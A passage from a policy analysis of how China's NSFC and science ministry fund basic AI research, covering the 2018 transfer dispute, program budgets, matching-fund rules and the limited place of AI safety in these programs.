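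Another explanation is that the program is entering its final stage. NSFC gave the larger projects of 2025 four years and those of 2026 three, so they all end on 31 December 2029. It also shifted money away from exploratory cultivation projects, which had about half of the planned budget in 2024, 10 to 13% in 2025 and nothing in 2026. Safety had its own direction only among the cultivation projects, so it was vulnerable to this shift. Graph neural networks, quantum computing and an open category for other ideas also lost their cultivation directions in 2025.

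Even explainability has become less prominent. From 2022 to 2025, between a fifth and just over a quarter of each year's directions mentioned it by name. In 2026 only one of eleven did, a project on scientific imaging. The count is crude, because another 2026 project doesn't use the word but studies why networks behave as they do during training. Still, the decline also affected explainability, which is in the program's name, so a loss of interest in safety seems an unlikely cause.

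The second explanation fits more of the evidence, but it doesn't explain why there is no large safety project. The rules for choosing projects may explain that. Every year NSFC has given priority to new AI methods and to uses of AI in science, and research that finds flaws in existing models fits neither priority. Safety was probably marginal to the program from the start and was dropped when NSFC had fewer research directions to offer.

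Other parts of the government were paying more attention to safety in the same period. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that in March 2026 China's economic planning agency called for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks, in slightly more specific wording than the year before. That September, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged the risk of losing control of AI. NSFC's commitment will be easier to judge after 31 December 2026, when the special program's grants end and NSFC must decide whether to replace them.

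## Does the ministry set the agenda for basic AI research?

Anyone who argues that MOST steers basic AI research through NSFC needs three premises:

1. MOST has levers over NSFC.
2. MOST's mission favors applications and national goals.
3. MOST has used its levers on AI.

Scientists who objected to the 2018 transfer worried mostly about the ministry's mission. There is much less evidence about what the ministry has since done with AI.

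### The dispute over the transfer

Hours after lawmakers received the plan in March 2018, Yang Jinbo, a physicist at Peking University, told the South China Morning Post that there was "fear everywhere". *‘Fear everywhere’* (Chen, 2018) reports that his phone kept buzzing with messages from worried researchers. One professor's account is weak evidence of what Chinese scientists in general thought, but others made the case in more detail.

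Hao Yue, a member of China's political advisory body and of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, asked the state to reconsider placing NSFC under MOST. China Policy's *putting NSFC under MoST suggests basic research must serve industry needs* summarizes his argument that MOST exists to develop high technology and bring it into industry, whereas NSFC supports basic subjects, among which he counted computer science. NSFC also had its own principles for distributing grants and judging merit. Liu Zhongfan, a member of the same two bodies, agreed that basic research might suffer. He wanted the education ministry to supervise the state laboratories that do basic research, and MOST to keep those that do applied research.

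Officials argued that a single ministry could coordinate research from the laboratory to the factory and waste less money. They still write rules to prevent one kind of waste, NSFC and MOST both paying a team for the same work. A 2022 notice from the offices of MOST, the finance ministry and NSFC normally limits the leader of a national major project to two projects in progress or under application, counting some of NSFC's largest grants. The program office for the new national AI project applied this limit in June 2026.

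The limit is weak evidence that the transfer was necessary. The finance ministry signed the same notice without being administered by MOST, so NSFC could presumably have signed it as an independent body too. The limit also doesn't cover General Program grants, which can still overlap with state projects.

### How far the ministry's levers reach

MOST's legal powers apply more to NSFC's plans and program guides than to individual grants. Its influence should therefore be greatest where NSFC sets the topic in advance, as in the explainable AI program, and smallest where applicants propose their own.

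In 2024 the General Program received RMB 13.2 billion, or 36% of the RMB 36.3 billion natural science fund, according to NSFC's accounts. NSFC evaluated it that year along with four other programs, which support early-career researchers, distinguished researchers, regional researchers and mathematics. The five together cost RMB 24.3 billion, equal to about two thirds of the fund, and most of them let applicants choose their topics.

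NSFC increased the number of General Program and early-career grants in 2026, although a ministry that wanted to direct science more closely could have pressed it to shrink these programs.

NSFC's budget also made up only 27% of China's spending on basic research in 2017, according to *Funding system reform for excellence in science* (2019), an interview with Li Jinghai, then NSFC's president. Even if the ministry had fully controlled NSFC, most of the money would have come from other funders, though the ministry is one of them.

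### National needs and free exploration

On 19 June 2018, three months after the legislature approved the transfer, Science Minister Wang Zhigang said that NSFC should focus on projects that can solve major challenges in China's social and economic development and national security. The critics had feared this, but Wang also asked NSFC to pay more attention to basic research, according to *Science fund to support innovation* (Zhang, 2018) in China Daily. The report mentions AI only as a tool that Li wanted to use in evaluating proposals, not as a research priority.

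That month NSFC's council approved Li's reform, under which applicants would sort their proposals by the origin of the scientific question. NSFC's *National Natural Science Fund Guide to Programs 2019* defines four types:

- original ideas that come from the researcher's own curiosity
- hot or difficult topics at the frontier of a field
- basic questions behind a technical bottleneck that matters to the country or the economy
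- problems that several disciplines share

Reviewers would then judge each type by its own criteria. A proposal to explain why neural networks suddenly start to generalize would probably count as frontier research, while one to find out why they misread railway signals in fog could count as a national need, even if the two involved similar mathematics.

NSFC tried the system in 2019 on its Key Program and on selected disciplines of the General Program. The disciplines it selected in information sciences were semiconductors and optics, not AI (F06), which suggests that MOST wasn't using the reform to redirect AI research. NSFC also attributes the reform to arrangements by the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, and says one purpose is to strengthen Party leadership of science funding. MOST appears in the guide's list of reforms in connection with a smaller change, in which rules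 it wrote with the finance ministry led NSFC to open one of its talent programs to some researchers in Hong Kong and Macao.

In 2024 NSFC reduced the four types to the present two, free exploration and goal-oriented research. Goal-oriented proposals made up 61.5% of that year's General Program applications. The share could be high for reasons other than national goals crowding out curiosity. Medicine, engineering and materials science supplied almost half of the applications, and much of the research in these fields has a practical goal anyway. Applicants may also pick the label they expect reviewers to like. The figure is weak evidence about AI because it covers all disciplines and counts applications rather than grants.

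### Where the AI topics came from

The argument is weakest on whether MOST has used its powers to influence AI research. F06 predates the transfer, and NSFC opens its 2026 guide for the explainable AI program by citing the country's "major strategic needs" in AI but doesn't name the body that defined them.

NSFC did not necessarily take the topic of explainability from the ministry. In *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, the 2020 guide for an AI project that the ministry ran itself, MOST complains that neural networks need too many labeled examples, are not robust and are hard to explain. NSFC gives the same three weaknesses as the reason for its explainable AI program. But the scientists at NSFC's Changsha forum had made much the same complaints before the transfer, and researchers in many other countries shared them.

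The use of Chinese hardware is a better candidate for a priority that NSFC took from MOST. In August 2022 MOST encouraged applicants for its AI project to work with Chinese chips and software, and in late 2024 NSFC asked for tests on Chinese systems in its special program on data science and AI. This order is consistent with NSFC following MOST. However, in October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which gave every Chinese funder a reason to promote Chinese hardware.

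Both bodies probably drew on the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017. MOST wrote its project guides to implement the plan, and NSFC staff named the plan as the background to the Changsha forum. The State Council also placed the office that promotes the plan in MOST, so the plan's influence is hard to separate from the ministry's. But MOST received that role before it administered NSFC and could have kept it even if NSFC had not been transferred.

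Under the 2023 reform plan, MOST also does the work of the office of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, which makes the question harder to answer. If a MOST official now writes to NSFC about AI, the official may be passing on the commission's wishes or the ministry's own. Party bodies could already influence NSFC before 2023. In its 2019 guide, NSFC left some requirements for its distinguished young scholars to the Party's Central Talent Work Coordination Group.

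Scientists also influence the agenda. NSFC has to consult them when it drafts its guides, and experts help draft the guides for national major projects. Experts who worked on the guide for the new AI project may not apply for its grants, which suggests that officials don't write the topics alone. When MOST and NSFC name the same priority, it may be because the same professors suggested it to both.

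Joint funds are the clearest case of an outside body helping to choose topics. A partner, such as a province or a company, pays part of the cost, and NSFC runs the review and pays out the money. In 2024 such partners supplied most of NSFC's RMB 3.59 billion in "other income". In a February 2026 guide for the fund it shares with companies, NSFC lists research directions under each company's name. One under China National Petroleum Corporation concerns the structure and industrial use of polyolefins, a family of plastics. Large projects of this kind receive about RMB 10 million each.

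AI now has such a fund too. On 30 September 2026 NSFC announced a guide for a major program under its Shenzhen AI joint fund, according to 科学网's *自然科学基金委发布8个项目申请指南* (2026). NSFC listed the topics themselves in its online application system. Shenzhen is home to Huawei and Tencent, so the city has reason to prefer research that local companies can use. The fund may well draw AI researchers toward applied work without MOST's involvement.

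### The ministry's own AI project and its successor

MOST can also shape AI research without NSFC by funding it directly. From 2020 to 2022, it issued yearly guides for an AI project under its Science and Technology Innovation 2030 program. It required matching funds for many tasks. At a ratio of 2:1, a team that received RMB 10 million from the central budget had to provide another RMB 20 million.

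| Call | Central budget (RMB million) | Tasks | Required matching funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 560 | 22 | 2:1 for key technologies and applications, 1:1 for chips, none listed for basic theory |
| 2021 | 534 | 21 | 2:1 for most tasks, 4:1 for two farming tasks, none listed for basic theory |
| 2022 | 472 | 16 | 2:1 for most tasks, none for basic theory, most AI for science or AI law |
| June 2026 | Not stated | 6 | At least 4:1 for every task |

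MOST's mission may favor applications, but its AI project also supported basic theory. Although the budget fell by 16% between 2020 and 2022, the ministry continued to exempt basic theory from its matching-funds requirement. In 2020 it also offered up to ten grants in advanced machine learning to theorists born in 1980 or later, who could pick part of a broad topic and propose their own targets.

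MOST also called for technical safety work before NSFC began the explainable AI program in 2022. A 2020 task on AI *anquan* called for defenses against malicious inputs and for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system stays within set limits. The methods had to work on networks with at least a million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. In 2021 MOST asked for machine learning that protects private data and withstands poisoned training data.

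The successor is a National Science and Technology Major Project on new-generation AI, whose first open call came in June 2026. A dedicated program office issues the calls, checks applications and organizes the review. It takes applications through MOST's online system, but its telephone numbers are in Shanghai, so it is probably not located in the ministry in Beijing. In its guide, the office requires the new tools to run on the platform of a "lead responsible unit" (主责单位) but doesn't name the unit. NSFC has that role in the national brain project.

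The June call was entirely about AI for science. The office planned up to 43 projects, each lasting two years:

- up to 18 on AI agents that propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyze results in fields such as chemistry and plant breeding
- up to 20 on scientific data, half of them on tools and datasets and half on collecting data from major research facilities
- two on computing systems that combine supercomputers with AI hardware
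- three on finding and correcting the errors of scientific AI

The agents must succeed in at least 95% of their tasks, attract at least 30,000 scientific users and contribute to at least five scientific breakthroughs.

The first projects started within months. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Shanghai Institute of Ceramics leads one on agents for developing materials, Shangguan News reported in November. Tianjin University leads another, also in materials science, with a total budget of RMB 100 million. The central budget provides only RMB 20 million of this, according to Tianjin Daily, so the other RMB 80 million is exactly the minimum match. If all 18 agent projects received RMB 20 million from the central budget, the total would be RMB 360 million, about three quarters of MOST's whole AI budget for 2022.

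The matching rule probably affects the research agenda more than any list of topics does. Companies that provide matching money cannot take it from other government research projects, so teams need partners with their own money, who are likely to want something they can use. In 2022 a scientist without an industrial partner could apply for most of the ministry's AI-for-science grants. The same scientist would find the 2026 terms much harder to meet.

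Safety is a small part of the new project. The three projects on errors must detect false citations, reversed cause and effect, experiments nobody could carry out, and attacks through poisoned external tools. They must also detect and repair at least ten new kinds of safety or security risk, and cut the average rate of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) by at least 15%. Three teams will compete on the same task. This work is useful for reliability and security, but it doesn't cover AI systems that pursue unintended goals or escape human control. The major project's overall aims include laws and ethical norms for AI, but none of the six tasks deals with them.

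The program office issued a second open call on 27 November 2026, with applications due by 27 December. This call added an ethics review for projects that raise ethical questions. Users can see the topics by logging in to MOST's online system. Both calls are for "open projects", which suggests that the office assigns other work without a public competition. Some of that work could concern basic theory or safety.

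The major project is good evidence that the state wants AI used in the sciences and pursues this through channels close to MOST. It is weaker evidence about NSFC. NSFC's explainable AI program also turned toward scientific applications in 2026, but NSFC published the program's guide months before the June call. Both probably followed an earlier national policy.

### How to tell the ministry from the rest of the state

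Drafts of an NSFC guide from before and after MOST commented on them would be the best evidence of whether the ministry sets the agenda. If an AI topic was added or removed at the ministry's request, that would largely settle the question. Such drafts seldom become public in China.

Published funding calls could also help show that MOST sets the agenda, if they revealed a topic that MOST promoted first, that was missing from State Council and Party plans, and that NSFC then adopted. Neither explainability nor Chinese hardware meets all three conditions.

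A researcher could also compare NSFC with a funder that did not come under MOST in 2018, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences. National policy would be the more likely cause if both moved toward applied AI at the same pace, and the ministry if only NSFC did. It would also help to compare the success rates of free and goal-oriented proposals within F06. If goal-oriented proposals won more often at similar scientific quality, that would indicate some pressure in the review to favor them, but not the source of that pressure.

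Disagreements within the state would be more informative, and AI safety may provide one. China's economic planning agency has urged faster work on preventing AI risks, while the June call for the major project covers only the reliability and security of scientific tools. If NSFC's next AI programs include substantial work on loss of control and the major project still does not, NSFC is probably taking its priorities from somewhere other than MOST.
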